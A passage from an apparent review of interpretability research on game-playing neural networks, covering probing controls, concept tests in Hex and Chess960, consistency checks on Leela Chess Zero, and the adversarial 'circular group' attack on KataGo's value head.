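Networks often carry information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A probe could still tell past from present in new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from ready-made word vectors. But in an artificial task without such vectors, they inserted a meaningless letter at random into half of the strings, and a probe could still detect the letter with accuracy well above chance. A game network's input contains every property of the board, and some may survive in its activations without affecting the value head.

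To test whether a network uses a concept, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained a linear probe with weights w and subtracted from the activations z everything that lay in its direction:

z′ = z − (w·z / ‖w‖²) w.

"Amnesic Probing" trained a linear probe on the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words, and removed the direction the probe used. It repeated this with new probes until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. BERT then finished its computation with the altered activations. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut its word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%. Removing information about where phrases begin did not hurt word prediction, although a probe had read that information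 with 85.1% accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

Kumar and colleagues object that the directions a probe finds may also contain other features the task needs, so removing them can hurt a network that never used the concept. This is especially a problem when a shortcut is correlated with the concept. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated subtractions with a formula for the smallest change that leaves activations uncorrelated with a concept's labels. But a shortcut that agrees with c on 99.9% of positions is also correlated with those labels, so the formula has to remove most of it too. A drop in performance would show that the network used c or s, but not which. The absence of a drop is also inconclusive, because later layers may use the concept in a form that linear methods don't remove. Activation patching avoids erasing a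 concept by copying activations from one position into the network's run on another.

Even when a probe finds information the network uses, it may rely mostly on features other than the ones the network uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in a language model that was answering "True" or "False". They split the model's activations into 16,384 features and compared the features that the probe weighted most with those that most affected the answer. The two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing 16 features on both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features only on the probe's list and 1% for 16 random features.

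Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, found an especially clear case of unused information in Maia-2, a chess network that predicts the move a human player of a given rating would make. They collected positions where it blundered at the lowest rating setting but found the best move at higher ones. Probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, averaged about 96% accuracy at every setting, yet in the lowest band of settings the network chose the best move only 14.4% of the time. They then froze everything except the final layer, which converts activations into moves, and retrained that layer separately for each of 71 concepts. After this, the network found the best move in 82.8% of new positions at the lowest settings. A final layer trained only on activations from the highest setting still reached 80.0%. The final layer is linear and can only reweight its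 inputs, so the information behind the better moves must already have been in the activations. Maia-2's training is unusual in discouraging the use of this information, because it rewards the network for reproducing weak players' mistakes.

### Concepts and controls in Hex

Lovering and colleagues combined probes with tests of play in Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling hexagonal cells. The study used a 9-by-9 board. Black moves first and tries to build a connected chain from top to bottom, while White tries to build one from left to right. Pieces never move or leave the board. There are no draws, and Black wins with perfect play.

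Lovering and colleagues used AlphaZero-style agents that Andy Jones had trained in 2021 for research on computing power and playing strength. The main agent's network had eight layers of 512 neurons and no built-in information about which cells were neighbours. The agent searched with 64 visits per move. Lovering and colleagues report that it won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, a strong conventional Hex program.

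They chose nine patterns that Hex guides teach:

- *Bridge, crescent, trapezoid and span.* In a bridge, two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them that each touch both pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the owner fills the other, so nothing can separate the pieces. The other three are larger patterns that also guarantee a connection.
- *Edge template.* The pattern guarantees a connection between a piece and one side of the board.
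- *Bottleneck and ladder escape.* In a ladder, one player pushes along an edge while the other blocks each move. A bottleneck lets the defender hold out. An escape is a piece already standing in the ladder's path, which lets the attacker break through.
- *Dead cell and captured cell.* A dead cell cannot affect the result, whichever colour fills it. A captured cell effectively belongs to one player already, who can answer any intrusion with a move that makes the intruding piece useless.

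For each pattern, they generated 2,500 boards by placing it in different locations and adding random enemy pieces. Boards without the pattern contained the same kinds of pieces, but with the pattern's own pieces scattered, so a probe could not succeed by counting pieces. They also made a *short-term* version of each pattern, joined to the edges of the board so that using it would win the game, and a *long-term* version that was not joined to the edges.

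As a control for probes of a Hex network, researchers rearranged the contents of the cells at random, using the same rearrangement for every board. The scrambled boards contained the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns. The researchers ran the network on these boards, trained new probes with the original labels, and subtracted the new probes' accuracy from the original probes' accuracy. A linear probe trained directly on the board should do equally well with or without the scrambling, because rearranging its inputs only rearranges its weights. The subtraction therefore also removes much of what a probe could read directly from the board.

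Selectivity was high for the short-term patterns, slightly lower for the long-term ones, and lower again for dead and captured cells. It was also low for the ladder patterns, which the probes detected easily. Ladder patterns lie along the edges and have few possible arrangements, so a probe can probably memorise many of them even when they are scrambled. Long-term patterns were easiest to read in the middle layers and short-term ones in the final layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that short-term patterns may require information from more of the board, or may be close to the output because they directly determine the next move.

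The scrambled board controls well for memorising but poorly for shortcuts, because scrambling destroys the shortcut along with the concept. A network that registered only two black pieces close together would therefore appear selective for bridges. Scattering the pieces does not solve this, because most scattered boards will not look much like a bridge. A stricter comparison would keep the two pieces in place and put an enemy piece in one of the two cells between them, so that the opponent could cut the connection by filling the other.

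### Play tests and the order of learning

Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the agent could use each of the seven positive patterns, which are all the patterns except dead and captured cells. They built 100 boards per pattern in which both players were one connection away from winning. In the bridge test, White fills one of the bridge's two cells and threatens to complete a chain. Black wins by filling the other cell and loses by playing anywhere else. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns to win.

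They forced the outcome in this way because the agent often takes a longer route to victory when it has a choice, and then fails the test without having misjudged anything. But they acknowledge that the right move in every test also blocks a chain that is about to win, so an agent might pass by learning only to block such chains. The scores differed somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the patterns still mattered.

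Testing 21 saved versions of the agent showed the order in which these abilities appeared. First, the correct move began to stand out from the alternatives, though the agent did not yet choose it reliably. About halfway through training, the agent began to pass more of the play tests when it used search, and the policy head alone improved later. Probe accuracy was also slower to improve than play, although both levelled off near the end of training. The first layer's weights came to reflect which cells were neighbours only after play had started to improve, so the network does not seem to have learned the board's layout before the patterns.

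Lovering and colleagues suggest that search discovers the patterns and the network then learns them. Search can find the saving move in a bridge by trying it, and the network gradually learns to recognise the pattern as it trains on the moves that search selects. An agent can therefore pass a play test before a linear probe can detect the concept in its network. This order does not establish cause. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent misplayed the same boards that the probes misclassified, and they did not alter any activations.

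### Wasted moves in Hex

The agent should leave dead and captured cells empty. Lovering and colleagues had it play against itself from boards that contained such a cell, and counted a failure if it filled the cell at any point. The fully trained agent still filled the cell in about 25% of the tests.

They attribute this mainly to the training loss, which counts every win as +1 however many moves it takes. In one position from self-play, Black had three bridges that guaranteed victory, and the network valued every available move at more than 0.99. These values differed too little to steer search toward the shortest route. The agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations from that position. MoHex, by contrast, has a hard-coded rule to finish its connection.

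The 25% figure is therefore poor evidence that the agent lacks the concept. If a player is winning comfortably, filling a dead cell does not change the result, so a perfect value function would score that move the same as the quickest win. The lower probe scores for these cells are some evidence of a weaker concept, but they may have the same cause, since a network gains little from marking them clearly if mistakes about them rarely lose it a game.

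Two further tests could show whether the agent lacks the concept or only lacks an incentive to use it. One would use positions where a single wasted move loses. An agent that had learned the concept of dead cells would avoid them there, even if it played in them in easy wins. The other would test the value head directly, so the result would not depend on which of several winning moves the agent chooses. It would swap a black and a white piece that occupy two dead cells. The swap cannot affect who wins, so the value should not change.

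### Probe scores and playing strength

The study by Pálsson and Björnsson that included the compression experiment also found that probe scores and importance are only moderately correlated. To measure how important each of six concepts was to Stockfish's evaluation network, they removed every training position in which the concept was present, trained a new network from scratch, and played 9,000 games between the new version and the regular one. They measured the concept's importance as the drop in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength.

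| Concept hidden in training | Rating points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The margins of error were between 3 and 4 points, so the loss for the invented, deliberately irrelevant pawn concept was not significant. The retrained networks had changed in sensible ways. For example, the one trained without any examples of a bishop-pair advantage assigned less value to a second bishop.

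They then probed the regular network for the six concepts, using a million positions and three kinds of probe. The correlation between probe accuracy and importance was 0.69 for linear probes, 0.68 for decision trees and 0.73 for small neural networks. The bishop pair and the knight pair had almost identical probe scores, although hiding the bishop pair lowered the rating about twice as much as hiding the knight pair.

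Subtracting each probe's accuracy on a network trained without the concept raised the correlations to 0.83, 0.87 and 0.92. Subtracting its accuracy on an untrained network did not help. For the two most important concepts, probe accuracy was noticeably lower on the network trained without the concept, while for the less important ones it was about the same. This suggests that a network encodes unimportant concepts whether or not it has learned anything from them, as Ravichander and colleagues found with tense.

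Six concepts are too few to rank the methods with confidence. A correlation of 0.69 from six points has an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.3 to 0.96. Pálsson and Björnsson also note that removing positions may have hidden other useful concepts as well. The games used searches 14 to 16 moves deep (counting each player's moves separately), and searching that deep could make up for some errors in the evaluation.

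Rating points are also an average over games, so they can miss a concept that is essential only in rare positions. Suppose a network lacks a required concept and, as a result, loses one game in a thousand that it would otherwise have won. Against an equal opponent, its rating would fall by about 0.7 points, well within this study's margin of error.

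## Chess positions unlike the training games

Researchers can separate a concept from the patterns that usually accompany it by testing unusual positions that contain the concept and follow the same rules. They check whether a probe can still detect the concept or whether the program still plays well. For example, a knight outpost is an advanced square where enemy pawns cannot attack the knight, and it is useful wherever the other pieces began the game. A network that has learned this concept should recognise an outpost even in an unusual position, where one that relies on typical arrangements of pieces may miss it.

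Chess960, or Fischer Random, is a good source of positions unlike the training games. The pieces on the back rank start in shuffled order, and Black's arrangement mirrors White's. The king must stand between the rooks, and the bishops must stand on squares of opposite colours, which leaves 960 possible starts, including the standard one. Pieces move as usual and checkmate still wins, but memorised openings no longer help. The positions become less unusual as pieces leave their starting squares, and after 30 moves many could have come from an ordinary game.

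### Probing a network on Chess960

Lomasov and colleagues used Chess960 to test a 270-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had trained it for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position from 10 million games on Lichess, an online chess site. The network learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move. It plays the legal move it rates highest, with no search, so its moves depend directly on its evaluations, unlike AlphaZero's. Even without search, it reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

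Lomasov and colleagues seem to have studied a value network, although they describe its output as move probabilities. Its input has 79 tokens (the units a transformer processes) and ends with a move. Among the versions Ruoss and colleagues trained, only the one that predicts winning chances after a move takes an input of that length.

The standard positions came from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. Lomasov and colleagues chose six themes that also make sense in Chess960. They picked 240 positions from strong players' Chess960 games, 40 for each theme. Experts rated above 2200 labeled these positions.

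They trained three kinds of probe. Two of them read the activations r at the last token, which represents the move the network chose. The first, a *concept vector* v, adapts the sparse directions of Schut and colleagues to pairs of labelled positions, one with the concept (r⁺) and one without it (r⁻). It minimises

λ‖v‖₁ + the average of max(0, v·r⁻ − v·r⁺),

so a pair adds to the loss only if v ranks it the wrong way round. The second was logistic regression, which compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. The third was a small neural network that read all 79 tokens.

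Each probe went through four combinations of training and test positions. The concept vectors had the highest accuracy (in %):

| Concept | Train and test on standard | Train on standard, test on Chess960 | Train and test on both | Train and test on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 82.2 | 72.5 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 | 86.9 | 76.5 |
| Advancing the f-, g- or h-pawn | 84.6 | 75.8 | 83.9 | 68.7 |
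| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 | 65.6 |
| Advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn | 83.3 | 76.5 | 82.7 | 74.2 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 82.8 | 74.6 |

All three kinds of probe did worse on Chess960 than on standard chess. Logistic regression on knight outposts, for example, fell from 79.6% to 67.9%. Across the 18 combinations of concept and probe, the drop ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and averages 7.6, though Lomasov and colleagues put the overall drop at 10–20%.

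Accuracy also fell with depth. The logistic regression probes mostly scored between 70% and 85% in layers 2 and 5, but between 50% and 65% by layer 15, not far above guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network mostly memorises configurations that tend to win, and that its deeper layers represent chess in an increasingly alien way.

### Other explanations for the drop

The probe itself can cause a drop in performance on transfer, even if the network encodes the concept equally well in both kinds of chess. A probe trained on standard positions may put weight on activations that merely accompany outposts in those positions. Kumar and colleagues showed this effect for features that always agree in training.

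Training the probe on Chess960 positions should help to tell these explanations apart, because if the probe is at fault, its accuracy should recover. The neural probe improved on all six concepts, logistic regression got worse on all six, and the concept vectors improved slightly on three and got worse on three. Lomasov and colleagues suggest that Chess960 positions are harder for the network to interpret, but the small sample could also explain the low scores. They used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on four-fifths of the data and tests on the rest. That left about 192 training positions, only 32 of them with the concept, to fit a probe with more than a thousand weights. Training on 192 standard positions would show how much accuracy a probe loses from having so few examples.

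The small sample also makes the size of each drop uncertain. If a probe recognises 72% of all outposts, its score on a random 40 of them could easily be anywhere from 58% to 86%. Some drop is probably real, because all six concepts got harder to read. A shift in the general level of the activations cannot fully explain it. That could make a logistic regression's threshold wrong, but the concept vector has no threshold and its score fell just as far.

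Lomasov and colleagues report none of the usual controls, such as random labels, an untrained network or a probe on the raw board. The raw-board probe matters most here because it doesn't use the network. If it also lost 11 points on knight outposts, the drop would come from the positions and labels, and would not be evidence of what the network had memorised.

A further control would give the probe only the chosen move. In a position that illustrates advancing the a-, b- or c-pawn, the best move is often such an advance, and the last token encodes that move. A probe could therefore score well without any information about the rest of the board. This would also help explain why accuracy was highest in the early layers, where the activations at that token are still close to the input.

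The labels can also be incomplete. Each Chess960 position seems to be labelled with a single theme, but a position with a knight outpost may have an open file as well. If the open-file probe responds to that position, the test counts a correct response as an error.

The deep layers may still contain the concepts despite their low scores. AlphaZero's later layers also lost readable information about threats and material, and Pálsson and Björnsson's compressed chess network contained facts that a linear probe could not extract. The neural probe might have found information that had moved to other tokens or changed form, but it was too unreliable to establish whether this had happened. It could have matched the logistic regression by ignoring the other 78 tokens, yet it scored 12 to 17 points lower on standard chess, so it must have trained poorly.

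There is also no direct evidence that networks become less human as they become stronger. The comparison is between early and late layers of one network, not between weaker and stronger networks. Among the networks that imitate human players, many concepts were easier to detect in those that imitated stronger players.

### Moves in unfamiliar positions

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested play instead of activations and reached a more favourable conclusion. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on the dataset from Ruoss and colleagues. The network predicts Stockfish's chosen move directly, has no value output, and is not restricted to legal moves. Before training, they removed the roughly 2.5 million positions, out of 528 million, that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as those with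 three white queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the network on these and other kinds of positions it had never seen.

| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Matches Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| Extra pieces of one type | 97.2 | 30.5 |
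| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| 3–15 knights and 2–4 rooks against a bare king | 90.2 | 2.0 |

A network that had only stored whole positions could not do this. In the puzzles with promoted pieces, the tested network's only illegal moves were with pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their own king to check. It made this mistake in 4 of the 342 positions that contained a pin.

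The result for Chess960 starting positions is weaker evidence than the results for complete games. The pawns start on their usual squares, so a network that always pushed the king's pawn two squares would score 100% for legality on these positions. In complete games, 99.4% of moves were legal in Chess960 and 99.9% in standard chess.

Agreement with Stockfish depends heavily on how many good moves a position offers. In most puzzles only one move works, so a strong player should match Stockfish often. In a starting position several moves are about equally good, so a mismatch need not be a mistake. The network's move was among Stockfish's top ten in 88.8% of Chess960 starts, but this is weak evidence of skill because there are so few moves to choose from. At most 20 are legal, and neither program ever pushes a pawn a single square, which leaves at most 12. A random choice among 12 moves would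 be in the top ten about 83% of the time, but would match Stockfish's first choice only about 8% of the time. The network matched the first choice in 22.7% of starts, which is better evidence of some skill.

The 2% score with many knights is also hard to interpret. Mészáros and colleagues count it as a failure to adapt, but a player with ten extra knights can win in many ways. A fairer test would check whether each move still led to a quick mate.

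They also had the network play whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It ranked third of the six players in standard chess, just below the second-strongest version, and fifth in Chess960. Its rating relative to these opponents was 224 to 253 points lower in Chess960, assuming they were equally strong in both games. Full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for each side in the Chess960 games, so the drop did not come from the network misplaying those moves.

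On Lichess, by contrast, the network's rating against people and programs was 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, higher than 48.5% and 42.9% of players respectively. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players lose strength in Chess960 too, because they also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. They could not control who played the network, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a loss of strength in Chess960 is poor evidence that a player lacks concepts, since human players who know what an outpost is still find Chess960 harder.

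The network did worst at Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. About 96% of the network's moves were legal, but it came last in the tournament, with 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black. Horde changes Black's goal as well as the starting position, and the network's input doesn't include the new goal. Even a perfect evaluation for ordinary chess would be wrong for Horde, so the network's failure there isn't evidence that it learned the wrong chess concepts.

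### Where the two studies disagree

Most of the two groups' measurements are compatible. In Chess960, one group's probe became less accurate and the other group's network played worse against Stockfish. The groups disagree about what the networks learned. Lomasov and colleagues argue that their network recognises strategic themes by specific configurations from ordinary games, while Mészáros and colleagues argue that theirs has more general structure than statistical pattern matching would produce.

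The best evidence for that general structure, though, concerns the rules of movement. To move a knight legally, a network has to represent where the knight stands, where it can go and whether it is pinned, but not what an outpost is worth. A network could apply the rules of movement in any position and still evaluate outposts by matching familiar configurations, in which case both groups would be right about different abilities. The specific dispute is whether the computation a network uses to value outposts correctly in standard chess also works in Chess960.

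Researchers could settle this by testing the network from Ruoss and colleagues, which outputs evaluations, on minimal pairs from standard chess and Chess960. The two positions in each pair would differ only in whether an enemy pawn can still drive the knight from its outpost, and a deep search would estimate how much that difference is worth. If the network's evaluation changed by about the right amount in both kinds of chess, the network would have a usable concept of an outpost, even if the probes transferred badly. If the change was right in standard chess but much too small in Chess960, Lomasov and colleagues would be right about outposts. Probing the same positions, with a raw-board baseline and training sets of equal size, would show whether the probes fail where the evaluations do.

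### Consistency checks on equivalent positions

That experiment would rely on a deep search to supply the right answers, just as the two studies relied on expert labels and Stockfish. *Consistency checks* avoid the need for a right answer by comparing positions that must have the same value. Suppose x and x′ are two such positions and y is their unknown true value. Whatever y is,

|v(x) − y| + |v(x′) − y| ≥ |v(x) − v(x′)|.

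If a program gives two equivalent positions values of +0.6 and −0.4, the errors add up to at least 1, so at least one value is off by 0.5 or more, though this check doesn't show which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that builds on AlphaZero. They used four checks:

- *Board transformations.* Without pawns or castling rights, no direction on the board is special, so rotating or reflecting a position leaves its value unchanged.
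- *Position mirroring.* Giving White's position to Black and Black's to White, along with the turn to move, leaves the value for the player to move unchanged. This works for any position.
- *Forced moves.* If a player has only one legal move, the position has the same value before and after it.
- *Recommended moves.* Playing the move that the program considers best should barely change its evaluation.

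They ran the first check on 200,000 random positions in which both sides had the same four pieces, and the others on 400,000 positions from master games. Leela searched with 400 visits. Its evaluations run from −1 to +1, so two evaluations can differ by at most 2.

| Check | Gap above 0.05 (%) | Gap above 0.25 (%) | Gap above 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
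| Recommended moves | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Forced moves | 6.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Position mirroring | 0.4 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |

Large gaps were rare but still appeared in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). Rotating or mirroring the board changed the estimated chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. The low rate for mirroring may be weak evidence about training, since any program that turns the board to the mover's point of view before evaluating it would pass almost automatically.

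Random sampling is an inefficient way to find such failures. Fluri and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to repeatedly alter and recombine the positions with the largest gaps. With Leela at 1,600 visits, gaps exceeded 0.5 in 0.05% of positions from random search and in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions from three runs of the algorithm. A low average failure rate therefore does not rule out clusters of positions where the program fails often.

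The recommended-move check is less conclusive than the others. In one master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%. The move was a blunder that allowed a mating attack. If Black had a better move, both evaluations could be correct, and the mistake would be in Leela's choice of move.

### Separating the value head from the search

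Leela's evaluations in these tests combine its network with a search, which can both hide and create inconsistencies. Fluri and colleagues used the recommended-move check to measure how much the search hides. The gap was above 0.25 in 11.2% of positions with no search, 0.5% with 100 visits, and 0.03% with 3,200 visits. Without search, the policy head chooses the move by itself, so some of those failures must come from the policy head.

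Stockfish's search can itself cause failures. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, repeated an earlier study that had found many inconsistencies in Stockfish when it looked only ten single moves ahead. They confirmed the result under the original conditions, but found far fewer inconsistencies in positions from real games with searches twice as deep. Stockfish skips lines that look irrelevant given what it has already examined, so the order of the moves affects which lines it explores. The researchers altered Stockfish so that it listed the legal moves in matching order for a position and its mirror image. At the shallower depth, this removed 95% of the differences in random positions and about two-thirds of those in positions from Lichess games. They therefore consider most of these inconsistencies a normal feature of the search.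 At the greater depth, matching the order made about half of the differences negligible but removed few completely.

Researchers testing a value function should look at the network's raw outputs. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) examined the value heads of AlphaZero-style programs in noughts and crosses, a larger version of it, and Connect Four. These games are solved, so the true values are known. In noughts and crosses, the program learned to play perfectly with search, but its value head confidently predicted losses in some winning positions. The errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. The value head also gave inconsistent values to symmetric positions, which Grupen and colleagues connect to the same failure to generalise.

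They used the inconsistency to improve training by adding, for each position, the rotated, reflected or colour-swapped copy whose evaluation differed most from the original's. They also made the program sometimes choose moves by its value head. Together, the two changes cut the value head's generalisation error by up to half.

A model can also fail a check because it misreads the position before evaluating it. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six general-purpose language models to evaluate 500 pawnless positions and the same positions rotated by 180 degrees. No model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for more than 10.6% of the pairs. The models often rejected the rotated position as illegal, and in 818 cases they gave the false reason that one side had more than one king. They had misread the text describing the board, so their answers are weak evidence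 of how they would evaluate a position they had read correctly.

Passing these checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. Rotating a board changes its appearance but preserves many of the shortcuts along with the required concepts. A value function that only counted pieces would give every orientation the same value, and so would one that always returned 0. A network trained on rotated copies may also pass because it has learned to misjudge all eight orientations in the same way.

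## Circular groups in Go: adversarial opponents and minimal pairs

While Fluri and colleagues searched for chess positions that exposed a program's mistakes, Wang and colleagues looked for mistakes in Go by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. This program learned to win by capturing large groups that loop around and join up with themselves. KataGo's value head misjudges these circular groups badly. People can easily build them by hand and edit them one stone at a time, so researchers have been able to investigate which feature of the position causes the error.

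### Training an opponent for one network

In self-play, KataGo's opponent shares its blind spots. Wang and colleagues kept most of the training method but replaced one of the players with an adversary, a new network that started with random weights. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position, but it could not see the weights and could play only legal moves.

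In self-play, a program's search uses its own policy head to predict the opponent's replies, because the opponent is a copy. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's policy head for those replies, so it could find lines that work only because KataGo answers them badly. An adversary with random weights would lose every game to the finished KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early versions of KataGo that did not search. They moved on to later versions as the adversary's win rate rose, and then gave KataGo more and more visits.

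The first adversary exploited the way games end. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo was using, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones, even dead ones. The adversary induced KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

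They trained a second adversary against this amended program, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. It won by capturing circular groups, and it was just as effective against the original KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82 |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72 |

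At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, and at ten million it needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search clearly helps KataGo, but the last two rows are based on only 50 games each, and the adversary's true win rate at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 84%. The adversary used 600 visits, and more visits did not help it.

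The adversary is poor at Go. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Since it beats KataGo but loses to beginners, it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. Wins by a generally stronger program would not point to any particular mistake.

### How KataGo loses a circular group

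In the paper, co-author and Go expert Kellin Pelrine analyzes a typical game, in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square group in one quarter of the board that was dead by normal standards. KataGo's stones enclosed it. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded those stones, until KataGo had a ring with enemy stones inside and outside. Until the adversary's move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. It played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game.

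In most of these games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The high estimate was partly justified, because KataGo had a winning position as long as it could still save the ring. Until then, the estimate was wrong only as a forecast of KataGo's own later play. It is more clearly wrong when it stays high after the ring can no longer be saved, which can last for many moves after KataGo has irreversibly lost, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

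KataGo's search should correct the value head if it reaches the capture. An expert's review of games from different stages of the adversary's training suggests why search often fails to do this. About 40% of the way through training, the adversary was beating KataGo playing without search by attacking large groups that were short of liberties. Most of these groups were not circular, and KataGo could usually have saved them until the last move. These attacks almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits.

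From about the halfway point, the adversary mainly attacked circular groups. It began to beat KataGo with search once it could make a group impossible to save at least three moves before capturing it. Search relies on the value head until it reaches the capture, and the value head rates the earlier positions as safe. KataGo's network therefore seems to misjudge some ordinary groups too, but search corrects those errors more easily.

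### Other programs and human attackers

Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which play better than any human. Its search still modeled the opponent as KataGo, so it constantly predicted the wrong moves. Even these low win rates are evidence of a flaw, because a player with a beginner's strength should almost never beat such programs.

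The misjudgement seems to transfer to other programs much better than the attack does. Wu ran the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions without search, and reported that all three misjudged circular groups as badly as KataGo did. He suspects that the win rates differ mainly because the adversary had learned how KataGo tends to play. Other programs may choose different moves and so avoid the trap by accident.

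People can use the weakness too. Pelrine learned the attack from the adversary's games and, playing without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used circular groups to beat several more programs. The attack therefore does not depend on the adversary having memorised an exact sequence of moves.

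### Two ways to count liberties

Wu's explanation starts from convolutions, the steps in which a network like KataGo's or AlphaZero's combines each point only with its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a large group, the network has to pass partial counts along the stones over many layers. Wu describes two functions that it might learn:

- *The set.* Find all the empty points next to the group and count each of them once.
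- *The running total.* Count the empty points next to one stone, then add the totals from the neighbouring stones of the same colour, which have each done the same with their other neighbours.

The rules of Go use the set. The running total needs a correction for empty points that touch several stones of the group, which Wu includes. Let aᵢ be the number of liberties credited to stone i, with each liberty credited to only one stone. The total that stone i passes to its neighbour j is then

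m(i→j) = aᵢ + Σ m(k→i),

where the sum covers the neighbours k of stone i in the same group, except j. If the group is a line of stones, the stone at each end has nothing behind it and passes on only its own liberties. The totals settle once they have travelled from one end to the other, and they are correct. The same is true of a group with branches. In a ring, there is no end stone, so the totals can keep growing.

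For example, a ring of 16 stones might outline a five-by-five square, with enemy stones on all the adjacent points except three, each of which touches a different stone in the ring. Counting the set of distinct liberties gives 3. A running total that travels clockwise keeps no record of which stones it has already passed, so it reaches 3 after one lap, 6 after two and 9 after three. At one stone per step, it would complete two and a half laps in 40 steps and end up somewhere between 6 and 9. Adding a second total that travels the other way would make the error larger.

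Now replace one stone of the ring with an enemy stone, choosing one that touches none of the three liberties. The remaining 15 stones form a line with two ends, and both methods give 3. (Simply removing the stone would create a new liberty at the gap, and both would give 4.)

An error of this size can reverse the predicted result of a capturing race. Suppose the ring has three liberties, the enemy group it is racing has five, and neither has two eyes. The ring loses no matter who moves first. A network that evaluates the ring as if it had six or more liberties would predict that its owner will save it, capture the enemy group and probably win the game.

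Wu compares the running total to the common programming mistake of exploring a network of connections without recording which points have been visited. A program with this mistake works until it meets a loop. Keeping the record takes extra memory, and in a neural network it would use capacity that could serve other purposes. Small loops, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such shapes appear constantly in training.

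Large circular groups whose survival is in doubt are much rarer. Wu estimates that they occur in less than 0.1% of games, which fits his impression that a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play. If he is right, the set is the required concept c, the running total is a correlated shortcut s, and training does little to favor c over s.

Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this account is qualitatively right, even if some details are wrong. He based this confidence on how the networks evaluate different positions and on how convolutions work, and acknowledged that he had no direct confirmation that the networks compute a running total.

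### Liberty counts in the input, and eyes

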